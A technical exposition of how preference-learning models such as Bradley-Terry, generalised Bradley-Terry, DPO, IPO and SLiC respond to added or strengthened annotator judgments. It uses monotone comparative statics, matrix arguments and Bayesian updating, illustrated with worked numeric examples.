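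The opening example with two weights provides a check. In it, H is the identity matrix, d is (−1, 0) and a is 0.5, so the gap should rise by 0.5ε. At ε = 0.1, the formula gives 0.050 and the exact answer is 0.049. At full weight, the formula gives 0.50 and the exact answer is 0.40. The score of the preferred response has gradient (1, 0), so eᵀH⁻¹d is −1 and that score falls as fast as the gap rises.

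For a small intensification, Bareilles and colleagues obtain the same formula, with a = 1 for every loss in the graded Bradley-Terry family. If the data contain several comparisons of y with z, their effects add up. A judgment already at the top of the scale cannot go higher, so it contributes nothing.

The third theorem removes the restriction to small changes. It assumes that each comparison's loss is convex in the parameters, which typically means the scores are linear. It also assumes that the regularisation is strongly convex, so there is exactly one minimum. The proof phases the feedback in gradually and integrates the rate of change, which is never negative.

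| | Two inequalities | Small-change theorems | Convex theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit that training must find | Global minimum, before and after | Local minimum with positive definite Hessian | The only minimum |
| Model | Any | Differentiable scores, smooth loss | Typically linear scores |
| Size of the change in data | Any | Very small | Any |
| Conclusion | Direction | Direction and rate | Direction |

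The two inequalities imply the convex theorem's conclusion without assuming convexity. Convexity still gives a reason to believe the premise that training reaches a global minimum, because a standard optimiser can find the single minimum of a strongly convex loss. For a large neural network, however, nobody can check that training has reached the global minimum.

Even the local sign doesn't strictly require the Hessian condition. The inequalities, like Topkis's theorem, also hold for local optima if θ₀ and θ₁ are the best points in the same region of parameter space. Bareilles and colleagues define local monotonicity in nearly these terms. The Hessian condition is useful because it ensures that there is still a minimum nearby after the data change, and it gives the distance the minimum moves.

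### Judgments weaker than the model expects

A graded comparison of strength r adds h(gap) = Φ(gap) − r · gap. This falls at first and then rises, with its lowest point where Φ′(gap) = r. Since Φ′(gap) is the average strength the model expects at that gap, the rule already mentioned from the 2026 paper by Fageot and colleagues becomes

sign of the change in gap = sign of (r − Φ′(g₀)).

The proof covers linear scores with a Gaussian prior. If r equals the expected strength, the new term has zero slope at the old fit, so the fit doesn't change. Any other r intensifies or weakens that neutral judgment, and the guarantee for intensified comparisons gives the direction of the change.

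For judgments spread evenly from −1 to 1, as in the earlier example, Fageot and colleagues (2023) derived an expected strength of coth(gap) − 1/gap. It rises from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.67 at a gap of 3 and 0.90 at a gap of 10, so the further ahead y already is, the stronger an annotator's judgment has to be to move it further ahead.

To see the sizes, take two responses with free scores and a penalty of half the sum of squared scores. Five earlier judgments with an average strength of 0.97 put y ahead by 3. A sixth judgment then has these effects:

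| Strength of sixth judgment | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 2.85 |
| 0.67 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 3.31 |

All four judgments favour y, but two of them narrow its lead. If an annotator revises a report from 0.2 to 0.5, the gap rises from 2.60 to 2.85, as the guarantee for intensified comparisons requires, but it would have been larger still if the annotator had reported nothing. This is statistically sensible, because a weak preference is evidence of a small difference, but it would surprise a user who expects every judgment for y to widen the gap.

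Half of the sign rule holds in any architecture. The two inequalities still give h(g₁) ≤ h(g₀), so after a judgment weaker than expected the gap cannot rise, but it can fall too far. With linear scores, a report of 0.2 moves the gap from 3 towards 0.6, where the model would expect 0.2, and never past it. Without convexity, h(g₁) ≤ h(g₀) allows any gap from −1.43 to 3. If a network can fit the old data almost equally well with a gap of 3 or a gap of −1, a report that y is slightly better could move it to the second fit, which ranks z higher.

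### Losses with a target or a margin

Developers can choose among several losses to train a policy directly on preferences. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) groups these losses into one family by writing each as a function of the gap u, measured in log-ratios as in DPO. The paper requires only that the loss be convex and decreasing at u = 0, which ensures that training pushes the gap in the right direction when it is zero. The loss must be decreasing everywhere to guarantee this at every gap. The last column below shows the result of applying the two inequalities to six losses listed in the paper, assuming exact global minima.

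| Loss | Contribution at gap u | Can another win for y narrow the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−u)) | No |
| Exponential | exp(−u) | No |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + exp(u))² | No |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − u) | Only above 1, and only between tied fits |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − u)² | Only above 1, and only between tied fits |
| Squared (IPO) | (u − 1)² | Yes, above 1 |

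Bareilles and colleagues exclude both SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) and IPO (identity preference optimisation) from their theorem on added comparisons, but the exclusion matters less for SLiC. SLiC's hinge loss has a kink at 1, so it lacks the second derivatives that their method needs, but the two inequalities don't need derivatives. If the gap at the old fit is below 1, the hinge loss is strictly decreasing there and the usual conclusion holds. If the gap is 1 or more, the new comparison adds no loss at the old fit, so that fit remains optimal. The gap can then fall only if training switches to another fit that was equally good on the old data.

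As *3D-Properties* (2024) writes it, the original SLiC loss also contains the term −η · log π(y), which decreases as the preferred response y becomes more probable. Only this term still has a gradient once the gap passes the margin. The loss on a comparison therefore depends on more than the gap. With η = 1 and a margin of 1 on the log-ratio of the two probabilities, raising the probability of y from 20% to 45% and that of z from 10% to 30% lowers the loss from 1.92 to 1.39, even though the ratio between them drops from 2 to 1.5.

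IPO is an exception, because its loss pulls the gap towards a target from both sides. The two inequalities show only that the gap ends up no further from the target than it began. If the gap starts below the target, it cannot shrink, but if it starts above, another vote for y shrinks it. This can happen even when every annotator agrees. Suppose y beats w, and w beats z. With a target of 1 and no other data, IPO fits both gaps exactly, which puts y ahead of z by 2. An annotator now confirms that y beats z. The best fit to all three comparisons reduces y's lead over z from 2 to 1.33 and its lead over w from 1 to 0.67.

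Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced IPO, with its target for the gap, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They did so because the unregularised logistic loss drives the gap to infinity when one response always wins, and the rejected response then ends with probability zero however large the KL penalty. They trained small policies over three responses on one consistent judgment per pair. DPO put all the probability on the top response at every KL weight they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the weight was large. The target gives IPO's loss a minimum, which DPO's loss may lack, but it also means that IPO can push the gap in the wrong direction, which DPO never does.

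### When training stops short of a minimum

If the loss has no minimum, the gap depends on when the developer stops training, and there are no optima to compare using the two inequalities. Regularising the reward model avoids this problem. For DPO, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard way to limit overfitting, but a policy whose training is stopped early is not an optimum of its loss.

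Even when a minimum exists, training only approaches it. Suppose training ends within δ₀ of the minimum loss before the feedback and within δ₁ of the new minimum after it. Adding the two inequalities then gives h(g₁) ≤ h(g₀) + δ₀ + δ₁. For an intensified comparison, the gap can therefore fall by at most (δ₀ + δ₁)/(c′ − c). For an added Bradley-Terry comparison, a combined error of 2 allows the gap to fall from 2 to −2. On 100,000 comparisons with an average loss of 0.5, an error of 2 is 0.004% of the total loss. The guarantee for a single comparison in a large dataset thus requires more precision than developers are likely to reach. The bound allows such falls but does not show that they are common.

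When a developer retrains from scratch, training may settle in a different local minimum because the random starting weights differ. The gap might then be 3 before the feedback and 0.3 afterwards, even if the feedback did not cause the drop. The small-change theorems cover only the case in which training stays in the same local minimum.

Flat minima are less of a problem for the sign than for the rate. If the loss is constant along some direction, H has no inverse and the formula of Bareilles and colleagues does not apply. The two inequalities still apply as long as the new loss still has a minimum. When the old best fits differ in their gaps, the new comparison favours those with the largest gap.

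With early stopping, the sign of the change in the gap can be guaranteed in one special case, where gradient descent on the full data takes a fixed number of small steps from a fixed start and the loss is quadratic. Linear scores produce a quadratic loss when the graded judgments follow a Gaussian distribution. Strengthening a judgment by one unit then changes the gap by dᵀMd, where M is the step size η times a sum of powers of I − ηH. If the steps are small enough, M is positive definite, so the gap rises no matter when training stops. With other losses, the curvature changes during training and M contains products of different matrices. These products can fail to be positive definite even if each factor is, so the sign is no longer guaranteed.

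### What a wider gap leaves open

Fageot and colleagues write in 2025 that an annotator who prefers y to z probably expects the score of y to rise and that of z to fall. In the opening example, the gap widened, but both scores fell and a response outside the comparison overtook y.

In DPO and IPO, a wider gap may not put y ahead of z, because these methods measure the gap relative to the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's target log-ratio is the reference policy's log-ratio plus a fixed margin. If the reference policy gives z a probability of 20% and y a probability of 1%, it favors z by 20 to 1, and a margin of 1 reduces that to about 7 to 1. The loss on that comparison is then zero, although the policy still prefers the response the annotator rejected. Only a margin above 3 would reverse the order.

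The ratio can also improve while the preferred response becomes much less likely. If the probability of y drops from 10% to 2% and that of z from 5% to 0.5%, the odds of y against z double, but users see y, the response the annotator chose, one-fifth as often as before.

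## The score of one response when responses share no features

In the opening example, the preferred response's score fell because the model used a single weight to score both responses. In the simplest models, responses share no weights, and each response's score is its own parameter. The preferred response's score rises in these models, but we cannot prove this by applying Topkis's theorem with the scores themselves as the choice variables, because a comparison pushes one score up and another down. The published proofs therefore use the sizes of the entries in the Hessian as well as their signs.

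### Generalised Bradley-Terry models

Fageot and colleagues introduced a family of these models in 2023, the generalised Bradley-Terry (GBT) models. To set one up, a developer only has to choose a root law f, the distribution of judgments between two equally good responses. If θ_y and θ_z are the scores of y and z, then

probability of a judgment of strength r is proportional to f(r) · exp(r · (θ_y − θ_z)).

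A root law that allows only a win or a loss, with equal probability, gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, up to the scale of the scores. Tournesol's model uses a uniform root law from −1 to 1, and its contributors choose among 21 levels. A Gaussian root law allows preferences of any strength.

Each judgment again adds Φ(gap) − r · gap to the loss, and each score adds a penalty of θ²/(2σ²), which is weaker when σ² is larger. The second derivative Φ″ is the variance of a judgment's strength at a given gap, so it is always positive.

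This variance also measures how strongly two scores interact. Each comparison of y with z adds Φ″(θ_y − θ_z) to the cross-derivative of the objective in the two scores. If nobody has compared them, it is zero. The objective is therefore supermodular for every root law, as it was for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

With a Gaussian distribution of variance 1, the interaction between two responses is 1 regardless of the gap between their scores. With a uniform distribution from −1 to 1, it falls from 0.33 at a gap of 0 to 0.10 at a gap of 3, so responses with very different scores affect each other less.

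### A push on one response alone

Suppose a developer adds a bonus δ · θ_y to the objective to reward a high score for y. The objective's cross-derivative in δ and a score is 1 for θ_y and 0 for every other score. Both of Topkis's conditions hold, so no score falls as δ grows.

Some other responses' scores usually rise along with y's. If an annotator found z nearly as good as y, and y turns out to be better than the model had estimated, then z is probably better than estimated too.

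In a small example, there are three responses, y, z and w. One annotator has compared y with z, and another has compared z with w. The root law is Gaussian with variance 1, and σ² is 1. The table shows the Hessian of the loss, H, and its inverse.

| | Row of H | Row of the inverse |
|---|---|---|
| y | 2, −1, 0 | 5/8, 2/8, 1/8 |
| z | −1, 3, −1 | 2/8, 4/8, 2/8 |
| w | 0, −1, 2 | 1/8, 2/8, 5/8 |

The scores change by the inverse Hessian times the push. A bonus of one unit for y is the push (1, 0, 0), so it raises the score of y by 5/8, z by 2/8 and w by 1/8, even though nobody has compared w with y.

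A higher rating for y has the same kind of effect if the threshold that defines a good rating is fixed. In the 2026 model by Fageot and colleagues, however, the threshold is learned, so a higher rating pushes the threshold down and y's score up.

### Why a comparison does not fit

Strengthening a judgment for y over z by δ adds δ · (θ_y − θ_z) to the objective. Reversing the sign of one of the two scores does not make this satisfy Topkis's conditions, as is also true for an ordinary Bradley-Terry comparison.

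A single test covers every combination of reversals, however many responses there are. It uses a network with one point for each score and one for the parameter δ. The link between two points has the sign of their cross-derivative. Some set of reversals makes every link positive if and only if every cycle in the network has an even number of negative links.

Reversing a variable changes the sign of every link at its point. A cycle through that point uses exactly two of those links, so an odd number of negative links stays odd and can never reach zero. If every cycle has an even number of negative links, we can start anywhere, follow the links outwards and give each new variable the direction that makes its link positive. No variable will need both directions, because every cycle is even. Mathematicians call such a network balanced, as in the title of *On the notion of balance of a signed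 graph*, and call the corresponding matrices Morishima matrices.

Strengthening a judgment always fails this test because the links among δ, y and z form a cycle with one negative link. The link from δ to y is positive, the link from δ to z is negative, and the link between y and z is positive because somebody has already compared them.

A new comparison can meet the conditions if no chain of earlier comparisons connects y to z. We can then reverse the scores of z and everything connected to it, which keeps all the old links positive. Amir and Rietzke's result for comparing two problems then applies, with the old objective in the middle. If the new judgment has the greatest possible strength, the scores of y and everything connected to it rise or stay the same, while those of z and everything connected to it fall or stay the same.

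In all other cases, the signs of the cross-derivatives do not determine the direction. For example, the Hessian of a loss for the scores of y and z could have the rows (3, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1). This is an M-matrix, which in the symmetric case means a positive definite matrix with no positive off-diagonal entries. The inverse of an M-matrix has no negative entries, so a bonus for y alone raises both scores, here by 1.33 for y and 2 for z per unit. But strengthening the preference for y over z by one unit lowers y's score by 0.67 and z's by 2. Y's score falls because the loss constrains z's score so weakly that it drops far enough to pull y's down too.

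### What diagonal dominance adds

The Hessian of every GBT loss is strictly diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is larger than the combined size of the other entries in its row. A comparison depends only on the gap between two scores, so it adds Φ″ to the diagonal entries of both responses and −Φ″ to the two entries that link them, and these cancel within each row. The penalty then adds 1/σ² to every diagonal entry, so each one exceeds the combined size of the others in its row by exactly 1/σ². The two-score loss above cannot be a GBT loss, because the diagonal entry in the second row of its Hessian is 1, which is smaller than 1.5.

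To find how the scores respond, we differentiate the optimum as before. At the best fit, each response v satisfies

θ_v/σ² + sum over v's comparisons of (Φ′(θ_v − θ_u) − r_vu) = 0,

where u is the other response in each comparison. Differentiating all these equations with respect to the strength of the judgment for y over z gives

H · x = e_y − e_z.

Here x lists the rates at which the scores change, and e_y is the vector with 1 in y's place and 0 elsewhere. If N is the inverse of H, then x = N · (e_y − e_z), and the score of y changes at the rate N_yy − N_yz. So the score of y rises if N_yy, the diagonal entry in y's row of N, is larger than N_yz.

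Fageot and colleagues explained in 2025 why it must be, using a random walk over the responses. At each response, the walk stops or moves to another response that annotators have compared with it. The probability of each move is the size of the off-diagonal entry divided by the diagonal entry. Because of diagonal dominance, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of stopping. In the example, a walk at y stops half the time and otherwise moves to z. A walk at z stops, moves to y or moves to w, each with probability one third.

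The entry N_zy, divided by σ², is the probability that a walk starting at z stops at y. To stop at y, the walk must first reach y, and from there it has the same chance of stopping at y as a walk that started there. A walk from z is therefore no more likely to stop at y than a walk from y. In the example, the probabilities are 2/8 from z and 5/8 from y. The same reasoning applies to every starting point, so the largest entry in each column of N is on the diagonal. N is symmetric, so this holds for its rows too.

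### The response that nobody judged

In the example, the response to each kind of feedback follows directly from the inverse:

| Change of one unit | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for y alone | +5/8 | +2/8 | +1/8 |
| Stronger judgment for y over z | +3/8 | −2/8 | −1/8 |
| Stronger judgment for z over w | +1/8 | +2/8 | −3/8 |

When an annotator strengthens the judgment for y over z, the score of w falls by 1/8, although no judgment about w has changed. Because the scores sum to zero, other scores have to fall when y's rises, and the recorded comparisons determine which ones. Here w is compared only with z, so when z's estimated score falls, w's falls too.

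This is statistically reasonable. If w was judged slightly worse than z, and z is worse than the model had thought, then w probably is too. But w's score also falls if w beat z, even by a wide margin, because under the Gaussian law the Hessian depends on which pairs the annotators compared and not on their judgments. If they had instead compared w with y, the same new judgment for y over z would raise w's score by 1/8. If they had compared w with both y and z, its score would not change.

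The penalty determines how closely w follows z. By the equation for w in H · x = e_y − e_z, w's change is z's change divided by 1 + 1/σ², so w falls half as far as z when σ² = 1 and nearly as far when the penalty is very weak. The effect also fades along a chain of comparisons. If annotators had compared a fourth response only with w, one unit of feedback for y over z would lower its score by about 0.05.

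The fall in w's score can change a ranking. Suppose both annotators first called their pairs equal, so y, z and w all score zero, as does a response that nobody has compared. If the first annotator then favours y over z by one unit, w drops to −0.125 and ranks below the uncompared response. An annotator could exploit this to lower w by criticising z, although each unit of feedback would have only a third of the effect of judging w directly.

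Learned rating thresholds have a similar side effect. Suppose annotators have rated y and w but made no comparisons. If the rating law is Gaussian with variance 1 and the threshold has the same penalty as the scores, the Hessian is the same as in the example, with the threshold replacing z. Raising the rating of y by one unit then lowers the threshold by 2/8 and the score of w by 1/8.

Fageot and colleagues limit the size of all these effects. If strengths lie between −1 and 1, changing a single comparison moves the whole vector of scores by at most about 5.7σ². They wanted this bound because people on online platforms often click the wrong button. The Gaussian law has no such bound, since one judgment can be arbitrarily strong.

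### The monotonicity theorem

The main theorem of the 2023 paper is that, in every GBT model with a Gaussian prior (the squared penalty used here), a response's score strictly rises when it does better by any amount in one or more of its comparisons and the other judgments stay the same. For a continuous scale, the proof adds up small changes, each of which raises the score because N_yy is larger than N_yz at every point along the way. For a discrete scale, the proof replaces each Φ″ with its value at some intermediate gap, which gives a matrix with the same structure.

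The proof works for any strongly convex penalty that treats each score separately, not only the squared penalty. The paper adds that the result extends to fits with no penalty, if we allow scores to be infinite.

In that paper, annotators could compare each pair only once. In 2025, Fageot and colleagues extended the theorem to cover both repeated comparisons and comparisons of new pairs. A repeated comparison strengthens an existing link, so it does not affect diagonal dominance. A new comparison of the greatest possible strength raises y's score throughout the proof, as the comparison's weight rises from 0 to 1.

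Under the Gaussian law, a judgment's strength has no maximum, so only strengthening an existing judgment is sure to help. The next table starts from two judgments of strength 1, one favoring y over z and one favoring z over w.

| Change to the data | Score of y | Score of z | Score of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Judgment for y over z raised from 1 to 2 | 0.88 | −0.25 | −0.63 |
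| Second judgment for y over z, strength 1 | 0.62 | −0.08 | −0.54 |
| Second judgment for y over z, strength 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.05 | −0.48 |

In the last row, y's score falls along with the gap because the new judgment is weaker than the 0.5 the model predicted. This rule holds for the score of y, but the 2023 paper states it for the whole vector of scores. Even a strong judgment cannot raise all of them, because they always sum to zero.

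### A gain on every competitor

When y's score rises in a GBT model, no competitor's score rises more. This doesn't follow from the rise in y's score alone, but it has a short proof using Topkis's theorem.

The sign conflict came from measuring scores from zero. Measure them from y instead, so that the coordinate of each other response is its score minus y's. Treat zero as one more response, with the coordinate 0 − θ_y. The objective then consists of three kinds of terms:

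- A comparison that involves y depends on one coordinate, so it creates no interactions.
- A comparison between two other responses has a loss that is a convex function of the difference between their coordinates, which makes the coordinates complements.
- The penalty on another response's score is also a convex function of a difference, between its coordinate and that of zero. The penalty on y's own score depends only on the coordinate of zero.

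The objective is therefore supermodular in the new coordinates. Strengthening the feedback for y over z now lowers only the return to z's coordinate, so by Topkis's theorem no coordinate rises. This means that y's score rises relative to z's and does not fall relative to any other response's. It also does not fall relative to zero, so the score itself does not fall. In the example, one unit of feedback for y over z raises y's score by 5/8 relative to z's, 4/8 relative to w's and 3/8 relative to zero.

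Diagonal dominance is still essential because the cross-derivative between zero's coordinate and another response's coordinate is the sum of that response's row in the original Hessian. In the two-score loss where y fell, the row for z sums to −0.5, so zero and z are substitutes and Topkis's theorem does not apply.

This argument does not need derivatives, so it also covers convex losses with kinks, such as the hinge loss in SLiC. It does not cover the Savage loss, which is not convex, when the data include comparisons between other responses. Measuring scores from z instead of y shows that no response's score falls relative to z's. The change in w's score therefore always lies between the fall in z's score and the rise in y's.

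Bareilles and colleagues had already proved with matrices that y's score rises more than any other response's. They showed that H · x must be positive at the response whose score rises most. Since H · x equals e_y − e_z, which is positive only at y, that response must be y. Their result covers both stronger judgments and new judgments of the greatest possible strength.

They also showed that a gain on every competitor raises the probability of y when the probabilities are a softmax of the scores, meaning that each is proportional to the exponential of the score. The same is true of the optimal policy with a KL penalty. There, the probability of y is

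π(y) = 1 / (1 + sum over other responses v of (π_ref(v)/π_ref(y)) · exp(−(θ_y − θ_v)/β)).

Every term in the sum shrinks or stays the same as y's leads grow, so the probability of y rises for any reference policy and β. If y, z and w are the only responses and start out equally likely, then at β = 1, increasing the judgment for y over z from 1 to 2 raises the probability of y from 51% to 65%.

The probability of w can move in the opposite direction to its score. Suppose that before this change the policy gives z 90% and y and w 5% each. After the change, y has 8.9%, z has 85.7% and w has 5.4%. The score of w fell, but z lost so much probability that w gained some of it.

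When responses share no features, the model has these guarantees but cannot generalise from one response to another. A response that nobody has compared keeps a score of zero, however much feedback annotators give on similar responses. A language model with free scores would also need a separate parameter for every possible response to every prompt. Bareilles and colleagues think language models are unlikely to satisfy a condition as demanding as a gain on every competitor, even for small changes.

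## Beliefs about the reward instead of a single estimate

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible sets of scores instead of settling on one. It starts with a prior probability for each set. After observing a judgment, it multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of that judgment if those scores were true. It then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

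The regularised losses in the previous sections are negative log posterior densities, up to a constant, so the best fit is the posterior's peak. The peak can jump when the loss has several minima. The posterior mean averages over all possible rewards, and its direction of change follows different rules.

Exact posteriors are infeasible to compute for large networks, so developers approximate them. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares the common methods. Ensembles use several reward models, or several small output layers on one shared language model, and measure uncertainty by how much they disagree. The Laplace approximation centers a Gaussian on the parameters of a single fitted model, with the inverse Hessian as its covariance matrix. Developers usually apply it to only the output layer or a small adapter. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead trains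 a model to infer a posterior over the reward from a few demonstrations in its input.

### When a higher signal is good news

One distribution first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every threshold, the first gives at least as much probability to values above that threshold. Equivalently, every increasing function has at least as high an average under the first distribution as under the second.

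Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, defined one signal about an unknown quantity θ as more favorable than another if, for every prior that leaves some doubt about θ, the posterior after the first signal strictly dominates the posterior after the second. If f(x | θ) is the probability of signal x given θ, then x is more favorable than x′ exactly when f(x | θ) / f(x′ | θ) increases with θ. A family of signals has the strict monotone likelihood ratio property if this holds whenever x is higher than x′.

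The condition is sufficient because multiplying each probability in the posterior after x′ by the ratio gives every value of θ above a threshold a larger gain in weight than every value below it, so the probability that θ is above the threshold rises. The condition is also necessary, because if the ratio fails to rise between two values of θ, a prior that allows only those two gives a counterexample.

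Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, gives a noise distribution that lacks the property. The signal is the true value plus noise between 0 and 2. The density of the noise falls steadily from 1 to 1/3 over the first unit, then stays at 1/3. If the true value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Signal | Likelihood if true value is 0 | Likelihood if true value is 1 | Posterior mean |
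|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

Raising the signal from 1 to 1.75 lowers the posterior mean, because a true value of 1 would usually produce a signal close to 1. Chambers and Healy (2011), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior*, showed that for every bounded prior that leaves some doubt, some signal structure produces such a reversal. Heinsalu found that a single noise distribution can produce the reversal for every prior with the same lowest and highest values.

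Careless annotators could have the same effect. Suppose the gap between two responses is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Annotators choose "better" 10% of the time at a gap of 0 and 30% at a gap of 2. They choose "much better" 10% of the time at a gap of 0 and 15% at a gap of 2, because some of them click the end of the scale by accident. Then "better" raises the probability of the larger gap to 75%, but "much better" raises it to only 60%.

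The generalised Bradley-Terry models of Fageot and colleagues rule this out by assumption. In these models, the likelihood ratio of a stronger judgment r′ to a weaker one r is proportional to exp((r′ − r) · gap), which increases with the gap. A learner that uses such a model will always treat "much better" as evidence of a larger gap than a weaker judgment would indicate, even if the annotators' habits make that a mistake.

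### The gap rises under any prior

In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the likelihood that y beats z is sigmoid(gap). It increases with the gap and depends on nothing else, so a win is evidence for a larger gap under any prior. The prior can come from any architecture and reflect any earlier data, since the posterior after one judgment is the prior for the next.

For example, if the gap is equally likely to be −2, 0 or 2, a win has likelihoods of 12%, 50% and 88%. The posterior probabilities are then 8%, 33% and 59%, and the expected gap rises from 0 to 1.02. Strengthening an existing judgment also shifts the distribution up, because it multiplies the posterior by an increasing function of the gap. Adding a graded judgment below the maximum strength may not shift it up, because the likelihood of that judgment can rise and then fall as the gap grows.

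This argument assumes exact updating instead of exact optimisation, and part of its result can fail under the usual approximations. Suppose the gap has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. An exact update on a win doubles the probability of a gap above 6, from 0.13% to 0.27%. The Laplace approximation raises the mean to 1.04 but shrinks the standard deviation to 1.50, so that probability falls to 0.05%. The new distribution therefore does not dominate the old one, even though its mean is higher.

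In an ensemble, the two inequalities from the section on gaps apply to each member. If every member reaches a global minimum and the new comparison adds only a Bradley-Terry term, the average gap across members cannot fall. But *RewardUQ*'s loss for ensembles of output layers also penalises the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair. For example, if y's score is always twice z's, this penalty shrinks both scores and the gap between them, so another win for y could narrow a gap that is already wide.

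### The score of one response

For a single score, Bayes' rule gives a simple formula. If L is the likelihood of the new judgment and E denotes an average over the beliefs held before it, then

new mean of θ_y − old mean of θ_y = E[θ_y · L] / E[L] − E[θ_y] = Cov(θ_y, L) / E[L].

E[L] is the probability the learner assigned to the judgment in advance, so it is positive. The expected score therefore rises exactly when the score and the likelihood have a positive covariance.

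If beliefs are Gaussian, the covariance between θ_y and sigmoid(gap) is the covariance between θ_y and the gap, multiplied by the average slope of the sigmoid. So after a win for y over z, the sign is that of

Var(θ_y) − Cov(θ_y, θ_z).

The expected score of y can fall only if the two scores are positively correlated and the learner is less certain about z's score than about y's. When it does fall, the learner explains y's win mainly by lowering the expected score of z, and the correlation lowers the expected score of y too.

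This happened in the opening example, where A scored w₁ and B scored 2w₁. If w₁ has a normal prior with variance 1, A's score has variance 1 and its covariance with B's score is 2. When A wins, its expected score falls from 0 to −0.41, close to the best fit of −0.40. N_yy − N_yz from the previous section is also the variance minus the covariance, because the Laplace approximation uses the inverse Hessian N as the covariance matrix.

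### Good news about one response can raise them all

A probability density p is log-supermodular if, for any two sets of scores x and x′,

p(x ∨ x′) · p(x ∧ x′) ≥ p(x) · p(x′).

For example, suppose two scores are both high with probability 40% and both low with probability 30%, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 15%. Then 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 exceeds 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the condition holds. Auction theorists call such variables affiliated. Statisticians call their distribution multivariate totally positive of order 2. *Classes of orderings of measures and related correlation inequalities* (Karlin and Rinott, 1980) uses this term and lists independent variables among the examples.

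Under a log-supermodular density, any two increasing functions of the variables have nonnegative covariance. This is the FKG inequality, named after Fortuin, Kasteleyn and Ginibre (see *Total positivity in Markov structures*, Fallat, Lauritzen and colleagues, 2015). If the likelihood of a judgment increases in every score, its covariance with each score is nonnegative, so conditioning on the judgment lowers no expected score.

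Beliefs based on comparisons have this property if the prior treats the scores as independent. Each comparison makes the two scores complements, as the previous section showed. Each score's prior depends only on that score, so it adds no interaction between scores. These priors can have any shape, including one with several peaks.

In the previous section's example with a Gaussian root law, annotators compared y with z and z with w. If they called both pairs equal and someone then gives y a thumbs-up, which has probability sigmoid(θ_y), the expected scores rise by 0.27 for y, 0.11 for z and 0.05 for w.

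### Comparisons are still mixed news

The likelihood that y beats z increases with y's score and decreases with z's, so the FKG inequality does not determine whether y's score rises or falls. Even with independent priors, the winner's expected score can fall.

Suppose y's score is either 1 or 3 and z's is either 0 or 3, with all four combinations equally likely. Annotators judge the pair five times under the Gaussian law with variance 1, and their average strength is 0.5. This practically rules out gaps of 3 and −2. Either y scores 1 and z scores 0, or both score 3, and these two possibilities are equally likely. A sixth judgment, with strength 1 in favour of y, fits the first possibility better. The expected gap rises from 0.5 to 0.622, but y's expected score falls from 2 to 1.755.

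This cannot happen if every prior is log-concave, meaning that its log density is concave, as with normal distributions. As in the previous section, we measure every other score, and zero, relative to y's score. The argument there needed only convex penalties and comparison losses, and minus the logarithm of a log-concave prior is a convex penalty. The posterior of a generalised Bradley-Terry model with independent log-concave priors is therefore log-supermodular in these coordinates. A win for y over z, or a stronger judgment in y's favour, reweights the posterior by a factor that depends only on z's coordinate and decreases as that coordinate rises. By the FKG inequality, no coordinate's expected value rises, so neither y's expected score nor its expected lead over any other response falls. This extends the earlier result from the best fit to the posterior mean.

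### Gaussian beliefs

For a Gaussian distribution, log-supermodularity depends only on the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. Karlin and Rinott show in *M-Matrices as covariance matrices of multinormal distributions* that the density is log-supermodular exactly when the precision matrix is an M-matrix, which here means that none of its off-diagonal entries is positive. The signs matter because the cross-derivative of the log density in two scores is minus the corresponding entry of the precision matrix. Lauritzen, Uhler and Zwiernik (2017) show in *Maximum likelihood estimation in Gaussian models under total positivity* that this is equivalent to every partial correlation being at least zero. A partial correlation is the correlation between two variables with all the others held fixed.

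Non-negative ordinary correlations are enough for the next thumbs-up to raise every expected score, but they don't guarantee log-supermodularity. Suppose y and w each have a correlation of 0.7 with z and of 0.3 with each other, and all variances are 1. Good news about y raises the expected score of w. But if annotators first determine z's score exactly, the covariance between y and w becomes 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.7 = −0.19, and the same news lowers the expected score of w. Log-supermodularity still holds after this kind of conditioning, as Fallat and colleagues note, so it is the more useful condition for a guarantee that must hold whatever data arrive later.

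Few Gaussian distributions meet the condition by chance. Fallat and colleagues drew 100,000 random correlation matrices of each size, and 5,004 met it with three variables, 90 with four and none with five. But combining independent Gaussian priors with comparisons under the Gaussian law gives a distribution that meets it for any number of responses, because each comparison adds a negative entry to the precision matrix.

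Even if the precision matrix is an M-matrix, a win for y over z can lower y's expected score. This happens with the two-score M-matrix from the previous section, where a stronger preference for y also lowered y's best-fit score.

### Decisions based on beliefs

Susan Athey's 2002 theorems on comparative statics under uncertainty relate changes in beliefs to changes in decisions. Suppose someone picks an option x to maximise the average of u(x, s), where s is unknown. If u satisfies single crossing in x and s, the best option rises with s when s is known. Athey proved that the best option also rises when s is unknown and beliefs shift up in the likelihood-ratio sense, meaning that the new density divided by the old one increases with s.

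To prove this, let d(s) be the gain from a higher option, which is negative below some value s₀ and positive above it. Suppose the average gain was at least zero under the old beliefs. Switching to the new beliefs multiplies each term in the average by the ratio of the new density to the old. The positive terms are multiplied by at least the ratio at s₀ and the negative terms by at most that ratio, so the average stays at least zero. For beliefs that shift in this way, the result resolves the earlier problem that adding functions can destroy single crossing.

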